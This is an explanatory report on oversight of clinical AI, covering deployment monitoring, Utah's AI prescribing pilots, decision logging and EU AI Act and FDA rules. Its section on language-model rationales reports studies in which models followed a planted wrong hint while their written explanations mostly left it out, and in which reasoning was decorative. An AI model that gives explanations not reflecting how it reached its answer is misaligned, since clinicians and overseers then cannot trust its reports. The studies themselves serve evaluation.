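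Ud Din and colleagues' review of explanations for medical images includes an emergency department deployment in which 45 physicians received a model's predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. More broadly, the review found clearer evidence that heat maps improve clinicians' opinions of a model than that they improve clinicians' decisions.

An unchanged diagnosis is hard to interpret. The physicians may have been right already, they may have missed a chance to correct a mistake when the model was right, or they may have rightly ignored a model that was wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the correct diagnosis for each patient.

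Together with Duke's experience, the result suggests that getting doctors to notice and act on a prediction is a separate problem from explaining it. Doctors can look at a heat map without changing what they do, whereas at Duke a nurse phoned the physician, who had to give an answer.

### After the launch

Duke's monthly meetings may be unusual. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software once it was in use.

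Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding. Researchers often write up a deployment soon after launch, and a study may not mention a committee that exists. Clinicians may also have kept checking outputs even where nobody had organised a way to collect what they noticed. But such informal checking is hardly reassuring. In the heart-sound experiment, most physicians did not report that the AI had deteriorated, and a hospital with no formal route for such reports will receive even fewer.

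Other, limited evidence supports this. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes a readiness checklist applied retrospectively to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the tools went live, procurement and data handling were relatively complete, but staff preparation, local validation, and plans for monitoring or stopping the tools were less so. The study also found that the process for handling disagreements between clinicians and the AI was unclear. It covered only two deployments and did not test whether different assessors would score them alike. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) makes the broader claim that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

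This order of priorities is understandable. A hospital needs a contract and access to data before it can install software, but it can start using the software without setting criteria for turning it off. Monitoring also costs money every year, and its benefits are hard to see while the model works.

Even willing hospitals have few examples to follow. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, calls for evidence on which measurements should trigger action and on how to measure alert fatigue, over-reliance and loss of skill. A hospital using Sepsis Watch could start by tracking the number of calls per shift, the share of patients with red cards whom physicians reject, and what later happens to those patients. A rising rejection rate could mean that the model is getting worse or that physicians are tiring of the calls, and the hospital would need the patients'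 outcomes to tell which.

### Review that loosens in stages

A pilot in Utah plans from the outset for human review to decrease. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, without a doctor's visit. Patients pay $4.99 a month, give some medical history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The software maps the skin and recommends a treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

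- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, gave slightly different numbers in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026), saying that the second stage covers about 500 further patients. In both accounts, only the first stage has a human in the loop, and physicians audit the AI after that.

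The skin map could serve as an intermediate representation, since a physician could compare it with the photographs. KSL does not say whether the reviewing physicians see the map.

A clean first stage would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If e is again the error rate, here counting only serious errors, and c the share that physicians catch, the chance that they catch none in n patients is

(1 − e × c)ⁿ

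Suppose one recommendation in 200 is seriously wrong. Even if physicians catch every error, there is a 61% chance that they find none in the first 100 patients. If they catch 40% of errors, that chance is 82%. Over 500 patients, these figures fall to about 8% and 37%, so the second stage is much more informative, but by then patients already have their prescriptions.

Fadul says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could greatly reduce the uncertainty if the cases resembled Utah's patients and someone had established the right treatment for each. KSL reports no accuracy figure from them.

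There is a reasonable case for reducing review. If the AI is very accurate, physicians who check every prescription may introduce more errors than they correct, and their time may be more useful elsewhere. Acne is also a fairly safe condition to try this with. A patient can stop using a cream, the weekly check-ins may reveal a bad reaction, and the company refers anyone who isn't improving to a clinician. Britain's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from a government scheme for testing AI medical devices, likewise warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control.

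The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before the acne pilot began, relays a warning from medical scholars that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A weekly random audit does little for the patients outside the sample. The published stages also depend on how many patients the AI has treated. A safer plan would make each stage depend on the measured error rate and return to full review if that rate rose.

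KSL's report dates from the pilot's second day and has no patient results. The company must send the state monthly reports that include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its own activities, but also provides for sharing anonymised data with outside auditors. The monthly reports could reveal serious failures, but showing that patients did as well as they would have with a doctor would require comparing them with similar patients treated by doctors, ideally with patients assigned to each group at random.

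In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone, and then review a random sample of about 10%. The law firm Hooper Lundy says that early comparisons of the AI's decisions with those of the supervising clinicians have found only incidents rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

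The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to that pilot and said nobody had consulted it. According to the state, board members did help develop the acne pilot. The board argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Comparing the AI's decisions with a clinician's, one renewal at a time, could easily miss this harm, because each refill might look reasonable to a reviewer with the same information as the AI, even if a doctor who examined the patient would have changed the drug.

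## Does the approach work with language models?

Much of what a doctor would want to know before renewing a prescription is in free text, such as a nurse's remark that the patient gets dizzy. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read such notes and explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations resemble the interpretability that clinicians have asked for, since a doctor who reads that "the sudden onset and clear chest X-ray make a clot more likely than pneumonia" can check both findings. But the model generates its reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the answer.

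### Do the written reasons drive the answer?

A plausible rationale sounds right, but it is faithful only if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers can't directly observe whether a black-box model's rationale is faithful, so they change something and see how that affects the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to reason in at most five steps and quote the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

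The other 90% of steps may still have influenced the answer. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack and a raised troponin level, and any two of these are enough for the diagnosis. Hiding any one of them leaves the diagnosis unchanged, yet a cardiologist could honestly cite all three. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

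The same problem affects a result from Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), who tested six models on 150 questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. Removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time, and did so less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But clear-cut cases would produce the same pattern, because several findings point to the right answer and the others still support it when one is removed.

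The better evidence comes from Afolabi and colleagues, who added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Because the researchers had added the hint, they knew what had changed the answers, and the models' explanations usually omitted it. In a hospital, the hint might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. A model could adopt it and then write a rationale that mentions only the patient's symptoms.

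In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in exam questions, such as changing "acute" to "chronic" or altering the patient's age. When they asked one small model which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, its reasoning still discussed the acute form. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the rationale nor changed the answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. But a rationale based on the edited question should have mentioned the new detail.

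Corrupting the rationale partway through also made almost no difference to accuracy, and the typical model did about as well when it wrote no rationale at all. Xu and colleagues call this reasoning "decorative", which is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful. A decorative rationale doesn't determine the answer, but it might still describe the relevant considerations correctly and help a reader check them.

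All three experiments used multiple-choice questions, and most of the models whose reasoning Xu's team could read were small. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning, and found no clinical study that compared a model's internal workings with its stated reasons. So there is no good estimate of how often a leading model's rationale about a real patient is misleading. Until there is one, a hospital shouldn't treat a rationale as a record of why the model gave its answer. A doctor can still treat it as an argument and check whether the findings are true and support the diagnosis.

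### What written reasons did for radiologists

A rationale can therefore be useful without being faithful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful rationales were to 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, with its mistakes left in: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

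| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

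The group shown step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) higher than the group shown a diagnosis with little explanation. Part of that lead probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. A radiologist who accepted every answer would have scored 5 points higher with that format. The lead remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when the researchers used only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although they note that this excludes cases where the support made a larger difference.

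Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists in the reasoning group repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. GPT-4 alone also outperformed all four groups, so agreeing with it was usually a good strategy. It would not have been in the automation bias trials where half of the cases contained planted errors.

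This is still one of the better results for explanations in medicine, and it came from GPT-4, which is now an old model. But the experiment tested whether the text helped radiologists, not whether the stated reasons had produced the model's answers.

### Confirming findings instead of reading an argument

*Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for ear infections, suggests that language models could describe the findings, their interpretation and the remaining uncertainty. In a stricter design, the language model only reads the notes, answers a fixed list of questions about the patient and links each answer to the sentence that supports it. A clinician confirms or corrects the answers, and a separate formula calculates the risk from the confirmed answers alone.

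Suppose a boy has hit his head, and the triage note reads "mum not sure if he blacked out". The language model enters "loss of consciousness: yes". The doctor opens the linked sentence and asks the mother, who is now certain that he cried straight away, so the doctor changes the entry to "no". In one published formula for brain injury in children, loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, which multiplies the odds of injury by e^1.58, or about 4.9. The correction reduces the boy's estimated odds to about a fifth. The doctor can say exactly why they fell, and the explanation is accurate because the formula uses no information about him beyond the recorded entries.

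That guarantee no longer holds if a second language model replaces the formula. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) built such a system for skin lesions in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*. An image-and-text model scores how well a photograph matches each of several concepts, such as an irregular border. The software turns the scores into a written list of findings, and a language model uses the list to choose between melanoma and a harmless mole. Neither model needs further training for the task, and a clinician can correct a finding by editing the text.

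No clinician did so in the tests. A program replaced all the predicted findings with the labels in three image collections. The 2024 preprint of the same title gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so that guessing scores 50%:

| Language model making the diagnosis | Image collection | Predicted findings | Corrected findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama3 (medical) | PH² | 64.3% | 75.3% |
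| | Derm7pt | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| | HAM10000 | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Mistral (general) | PH² | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| | Derm7pt | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| | HAM10000 | 53.5% | 58.0% |

Correcting the findings helped every time, but on the HAM10000 images one language model reached 80% with the correct findings and Mistral only 58%. The findings evidently contained enough information for a much better result than Mistral's. A dermatologist who had corrected every finding would still often have received a wrong diagnosis from Mistral, with no way to see where the reasoning failed.

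*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) describes a more recent skin model. Its score rose 8.8 points, to 82.8%, when its developers inserted the correct values for 18 concepts, and its predictions got worse when they inserted wrong ones. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the model's answers, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

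### Clinicians who review the questions

The brain-injury formula comes from HACHI, a method for building prediction models from clinical notes. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, describe how it works:

1. A language model condenses each patient's notes into key phrases, and a statistical tool finds the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome.
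2. An AI agent uses these to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has lost consciousness.
3. The language model answers each question for every patient from the notes.
4. The software fits a logistic regression to the answers and keeps a new question if it predicts better than the one it would replace.
5. A team of clinicians and data scientists inspects the questions, the answers and the patients the model got wrong. They change the instructions or the data and start another round.

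The first model predicts which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury. The team started with records from two emergency departments in California, covering 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without. After one round, a model with five questions had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team.

Two of the five questions were suspicious. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, so the model was using what staff chose to write down. Another was about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover only from the CT scan that the model was supposed to help them decide on. This is data leakage, meaning that the training data contain information that would not be available when the model is used. It differs from the leakage in concept bottleneck models. The team had already excluded notes written after the scan,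 but some children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis, and some of the remaining notes mentioned scan results. Without these patients, the same model's AUC was 0.88.

In the second round, a normal coma score appeared to raise the risk of brain injury, so the team required each weight to have the direction that the language model predicted on medical grounds. This made the formula more believable, but it can also hide bad data that a weight in the wrong direction might have revealed.

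After the third round, the AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland hospital but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied about a quarter of the patients. Giving the two sites equal weight raised the Mission Bay figure to 0.86 without lowering Oakland's. The final model had an overall AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 on the same notes for PECARN, the most widely used rule for deciding which injured children need a scan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PECARN because its designers wanted above all to avoid missing injuries, and doctors apply it to children they have examined. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the new model correctly cleared more uninjured children than PECARN (81% vs. 56%) but also missed more brain injuries (9% vs. 6%).

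The second model uses ten questions to predict kidney injury after general surgery. Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 after the team told the agent to consider the type of operation as well as the patient. The reviewers objected that some questions, such as those about "high-risk surgery", were vague enough that two clinicians might answer them differently for the same patient. In the third round, the agent had to add examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 ml. The AUC rose to 0.73, which Feng and colleagues credit to the clearer definitions. But the AUC on patients from a later period went from 0.77 to 0.76, so the main benefit may be more consistent answers. An older kidney model had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.67 across the two periods. Even the final version is a modest predictor. If it were set to catch 92% of kidney injuries, it would also flag 69% of the patients who don't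 develop one.

The teams spent one to two hours reviewing each round, and three or four rounds were enough. That is little time for what they found, though each team had only one practising clinician, and another doctor might have noticed different problems. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), which discusses HACHI's design, leaves open how often and when people should step in.

In HACHI, people review the model while it is being built, so they can find faults that wouldn't be visible when checking a single patient's answers. A doctor who checked "brain bleed: yes" against a child's note would have found it correct. The team saw the problem because they asked why the model included that question. Their review can't catch errors the language model makes when it reads a future patient's note. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians answer the questions themselves when they see the patient,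 which would remove the language model from routine use and leave a short formula that anyone can follow. However, the published accuracy was measured using answers that a language model extracted from notes. Clinicians may answer differently, and the researchers say the models still need testing in live care.

### Links back to the record

If a language model fills in the answers for each patient, the clinician needs a quick way to check them. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested one with 46 clinicians and medical students. Clicking a sentence in an AI-written summary opens the original note at the sentence that supports it. Participants rated the display an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. The researchers used two invented patient charts and did not measure whether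 anyone caught an error. Some of them work for the company Abstractive Health.

To find the supporting sentence, the software converts sentences into lists of numbers and picks the one in the note whose numbers are most similar to the summary's. It labels a match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. But sentences with similar wording can have opposite meanings. "Patient denies chest pain" may well count as a close match for "patient has chest pain", so the clinician still has to read the sentence. The display also shows only one source sentence, even when the summary combines several.

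A language model can instead cite the passages itself. In tests described in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a model's citations included 85% of the relevant text, and 86% of what it cited was relevant. The cited passages still made up about a third of the note, which is a lot to read for someone checking many answers.

*Detecting Citation Veneer* uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but are wrong or poorly supported. Presenting old information as current can create this problem. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports that a model presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as belonging to the current visit. Giving the model worked examples greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. If a summary linked to one of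 these old results, the doctor would find a genuine test result and might well accept it as current unless the display also showed its date.

Some evidence suggests that people and language models can extract data well together. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that having a language model extract data from patient records and a person verify it was faster and more accurate than fully manual review. The data was for a research database, so a reviewer could take the time to resolve an ambiguous note, which a doctor in a clinic often can't do.

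### What the summary leaves out

Links help clinicians check only what a summary includes, so they don't reveal omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found five statements that the record did not support and 46 important omissions. In another evaluation, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

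Checking a summary for omissions takes much longer than checking what it says. The 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied produced 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about 580 per stay. If a summary has 20 sentences and a doctor takes 15 seconds to check each one against its source, the check takes five minutes. Reading all 580 sentences to see what is missing, at four seconds each, would take almost 40 minutes, and the summary would then have saved no reading.

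A fixed list of questions makes some omissions visible, because every question needs an answer. If the notes don't mention whether the boy lost consciousness, the entry can read "not mentioned", and the doctor knows to ask. But the entry may also read "not mentioned" because the language model overlooked a line in the nursing notes. Since that answer has no sentence to link to, the doctor can check it only by searching the notes or asking the family. If no question covers an important detail, the entries won't show that it is missing.

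OmitEHR is designed to shorten the search. Lin and colleagues trained a model on summaries that clinicians had written for past patients, so that it learned which sentences in a record usually end up in a summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong there. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of them, and the software flags any that the summary leaves out. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 US cents.

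In a test on 25 hospital stays, two doctors reviewed the top ten flagged sentences for each summary written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one doctor judged 5.6 of the ten to be meaningful omissions. This is a useful result for so little reading, but it is worrying that the summaries left out so much. The doctors often had to judge what mattered for patients they had never met, and the brief explanation a language model wrote for each sentence may have swayed them. The tool also learned what is important from past summaries, so it may overlook whatever clinicians habitually leave out.

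Some information never reaches the record. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* (Štajduhar, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has stopped taking a medicine without anyone writing it down. Even if every link in the summary led to a real prescription, the doctor would still have to ask whether the patient takes the medicine.

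## What has to be recorded, and what do regulators require?

A reviewer needs both the software's log and the doctor's notes to reconstruct a decision. If a patient tells the doctor that she stopped her tablets in March, the software's log won't contain it, and a colleague who reviews the case a year later will know only if someone wrote it down. The doctor's notes, however, may not show what the software recommended.

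### One patient's record

The patient in this example is invented. She is 76 and has wet macular degeneration, and her clinic injects a drug into the eye whenever the disease is active. A network outlines the fluid on her eye scan. The software then adds up the volume and classes the disease as active if the total is above 10 nanolitres. On 3 March it finds two patches totalling 14 nanolitres. Dr Lane decides that the smaller patch is only a shadow and deletes it, which brings the total below the threshold. The full record looks like this:

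| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its time | Left eye, scan 5518, scanner B, 3 March 2026, 09:42 | Did the software read the right eye, on a current scan? |
| Versions | Fluid model 4.2, viewer 7.0, threshold 10 nl | Can someone repeat the calculation? Who else got this version? |
| Intermediate features | Patch A, 9 nl; patch B, 5 nl; both outlines saved | Did the software misread the scan? |
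| Output and uncertainty | 14 nl, "active"; five runs gave 8 to 16 nl | How close was the result to the threshold? |
| What the clinician saw | One outline and the total; tab with the five runs not opened | Could the clinician tell that the result was doubtful? |
| What the clinician changed | Patch B deleted; new total 9 nl, "stable" | Which judgement reversed the result? |
| Reason | "Shadow of a blood vessel, not fluid" | Does the scan support it? |
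| Reviewer and time | Dr Lane, opened 10:14:05, saved 10:16:20 | Who can explain the decision, and how long did they look? |
| Action | 10:25, no injection, next visit in eight weeks | Did the review come before the action? |
| Outcome | 28 April, 31 nl, two lines of vision lost | Does anyone need to look at this case again? |

The patient lost vision, so an investigator opens the scan and looks at patch B. If it is fluid, Dr Lane was wrong to delete it. If it is a shadow, the correction was right, and either the disease flared up after the visit or the threshold is too high for this patient. The display may also be at fault, because the five runs gave totals on both sides of the threshold but these were shown only behind a tab.

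An accept-or-reject button would have recorded only "Dr Lane, 10:16, rejected". The investigator could not tell whether Dr Lane doubted a patch, disagreed with the threshold or was respecting the patient's wish to avoid an injection. The investigator would learn even less from "accepted", because the record would be the same whether the doctor studied the scan for two minutes or never looked at it.

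Some of this information is lost if the software doesn't capture it immediately, as Royce Priem points out in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum. Later paperwork can't recover what the clinician saw or whether they could still intervene. The record therefore includes the unopened tab, and also the time of the action, because approval given after an injection would not have been a check.

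Published proposals cover many of these fields. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of each use of a model that includes the model's version, the patient, the inputs, the outputs and, where feasible, the outcome. If a scan is too large to copy into the log, the log stores an identifier for retrieving it. *ClinGuard* (2026) adds a hash of the information the system received. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital can use the hash to check that scan 5518 is still the original, but not to recover the scan if it has been deleted.

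Technical logs tend to record less about the clinician than about the system. The example entry in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* identifies the user, the query, the sources and the output, but has no field for what the clinician did next. It also stores the system's chain of reasoning, which may help a reviewer check the sources even if it doesn't faithfully reflect how the system produced the output. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* calls for more detail about the clinician's review: the output they reviewed, its main limitations and how they interpreted it.

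A detailed record also lets reviewers experiment with past decisions. Decision2Care, an AI agent that proposes the next step in a patient's care from a fixed list of options, records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers could go through a missed diagnosis step by step, as doctors do at a conference on deaths and complications. They could also remove a test result from the chart and rerun the agent to see whether it had relied on that result. Rerunning the agent is possible only if the hospital has kept the inputs and can still run the same version. The evaluation used past cases, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would make good use of such records.

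The software can fill in nearly every field by itself. Dr Lane has to delete the patch anyway, so the only extra task is to give a reason. The software should lock that reason when Dr Lane saves it and date any later additions, because a reason written after the patient has lost vision is much less informative.

### What many records reveal together

On its own, Dr Lane's deletion looks like an ordinary correction. Suppose the clinic collects 1,000 records, 500 from each of its two scanners, and clinicians deleted a patch beneath a blood vessel in 10 of scanner A's scans and 65 of scanner B's. The network probably misreads scanner B's images, and the developer may be able to retrain it, as De Fauw and colleagues did for their new scanner. But if one doctor made 60 of the 65 deletions, that doctor may be wrong, or the others may be missing the fault. A second specialist could reread those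 scans to find out.

Very few overrides can also be a warning. With e, c and f standing as before for the model's error rate, the share of errors that clinicians catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override, the override rate is

r = ec + (1 − e)f

The second term can't be negative, so c is at most r ÷ e. If the software is wrong for 5% of patients and clinicians override 0.3% of its outputs, they catch at most 6% of its errors, even if every override is right.

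The calculation needs an error rate from the clinic's own patients. If the software is wrong for only 0.3% of them, the same override rate could mean clinicians catch every error. The clinic can estimate the error rate by having a specialist read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's results.

Review times also need careful interpretation. Four seconds is too short to inspect 128 slices, but the doctor may have already studied the scan in another program. It is more useful to check whether reviews take longer when the software's runs disagree. If doctors spend four seconds on a scan whether or not the runs agree, they probably aren't checking the outlines. Managers should be wary of making review time a target, because staff can meet it by leaving a scan open without looking at it.

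Reasons for overrides are easier to count if the clinician chooses a category before adding a comment. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, gives grounds for an override that could serve as categories: poor input, missing data, low confidence, or a conflict with anatomy, guidelines or the patient's goals. Pan also recommends logging overrides with the outcomes that follow. A clinic that counted every override as a model error would misjudge its software, because a patient may refuse an injection even when the software measured the fluid correctly.

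### Which medical systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The main route to high-risk status is through product law. Annex I of the Act lists the EU's laws on medical devices and laboratory tests, and an AI device that needs an outside body's assessment under those laws is automatically high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that only a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some devices in the lowest risk class, may not be high-risk. The clinic's fluid software would very probably be high-risk. AI that only makes a device more convenient might not be, because amendments in July 2026 narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component (European Parliament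 and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and access to essential services. As adopted in 2024, it includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

The duties covering logging, user information and oversight, and those on deployers, do not apply yet because the July amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which includes most medical AI.

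The duties may also shrink before then. A new Article 2(13), set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products covered by other laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. These articles include the rules on logs, user information and oversight, but not Article 26, which covers hospitals and others that use the systems.

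A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 goes further. Osborne Clarke says it would move the medical device laws to another section of Annex I, where the Act applies only to a limited extent. The high-risk requirements would then cover medical devices only if the Commission explicitly applied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The July amendments did not move the device laws.

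### Logs, information and oversight

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also includes a minimum list of log fields, including the identity of the people who verified a result, but that list applies only to systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Article 12 does not require the eye clinic's log to name Dr Lane or give a reason for deleting the patch.

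*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging to comply with Article 12. Staff could then trace what the AI had done, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the person who checked the result. Identifying individuals in the log would mean changing the login and logging systems and might conflict with data privacy.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs and versions is not enough to comply, and that the log should also show checkpoints, repairs and who owned the final decision. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't mention any of these three additions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) puts more weight on Article 14 and argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that oversight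 was possible. That seems the safer reading, because it gives hospitals a practical reason to keep the fuller record without claiming that Article 12 requires it.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to give users what they need to oversee the system and interpret its output (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). The same paper notes that the Act prescribes outcomes rather than designs. A manufacturer may therefore use a concept bottleneck, a tissue map or something else.

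Article 14 is about oversight itself. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
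- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely.

Dr Lane's viewer supports overriding well, since deleting a patch produces a new result. It supports interpretation less well because it does not show the range of the five runs. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out hospitals' own duties. They must follow the system's instructions and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The page doesn't list time as a requirement, but a hospital that gives an overseer four seconds per scan could hardly claim to provide the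 necessary support.

Hospitals must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough for the invented patient, whose vision had declined by April, but too short for a missed cancer that comes to light two years later. A hospital therefore needs to keep the logs for as long as it keeps the patient's chart.

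### What can the patient ask for?

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page says the deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The hospital could do this from the decision record, without explaining the network's parameters. It would tell the patient that the software measured 14 nanolitres, that Dr Lane judged one patch to be a shadow, and that the clinic therefore postponed the injection.

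But the right in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. It excludes software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, so this patient could not use it. A patient whom an emergency triage system had ranked as non-urgent might be able to. AlgoSoc adds that the right matters only where data protection law doesn't already provide one. That law may offer little here, because its rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

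It is also unclear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. Before the July amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the start date as 2 August 2026. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the postponement as covering two sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If nothing else moved the date, patients may already have a right to explanations from hospitals that do not yet have to keep the logs.

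### The American test

US law starts from a different place. Software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but an amendment in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria are law. To be exempt, software must

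1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline
3. support or make recommendations to a health professional, without replacing their judgement
4. let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

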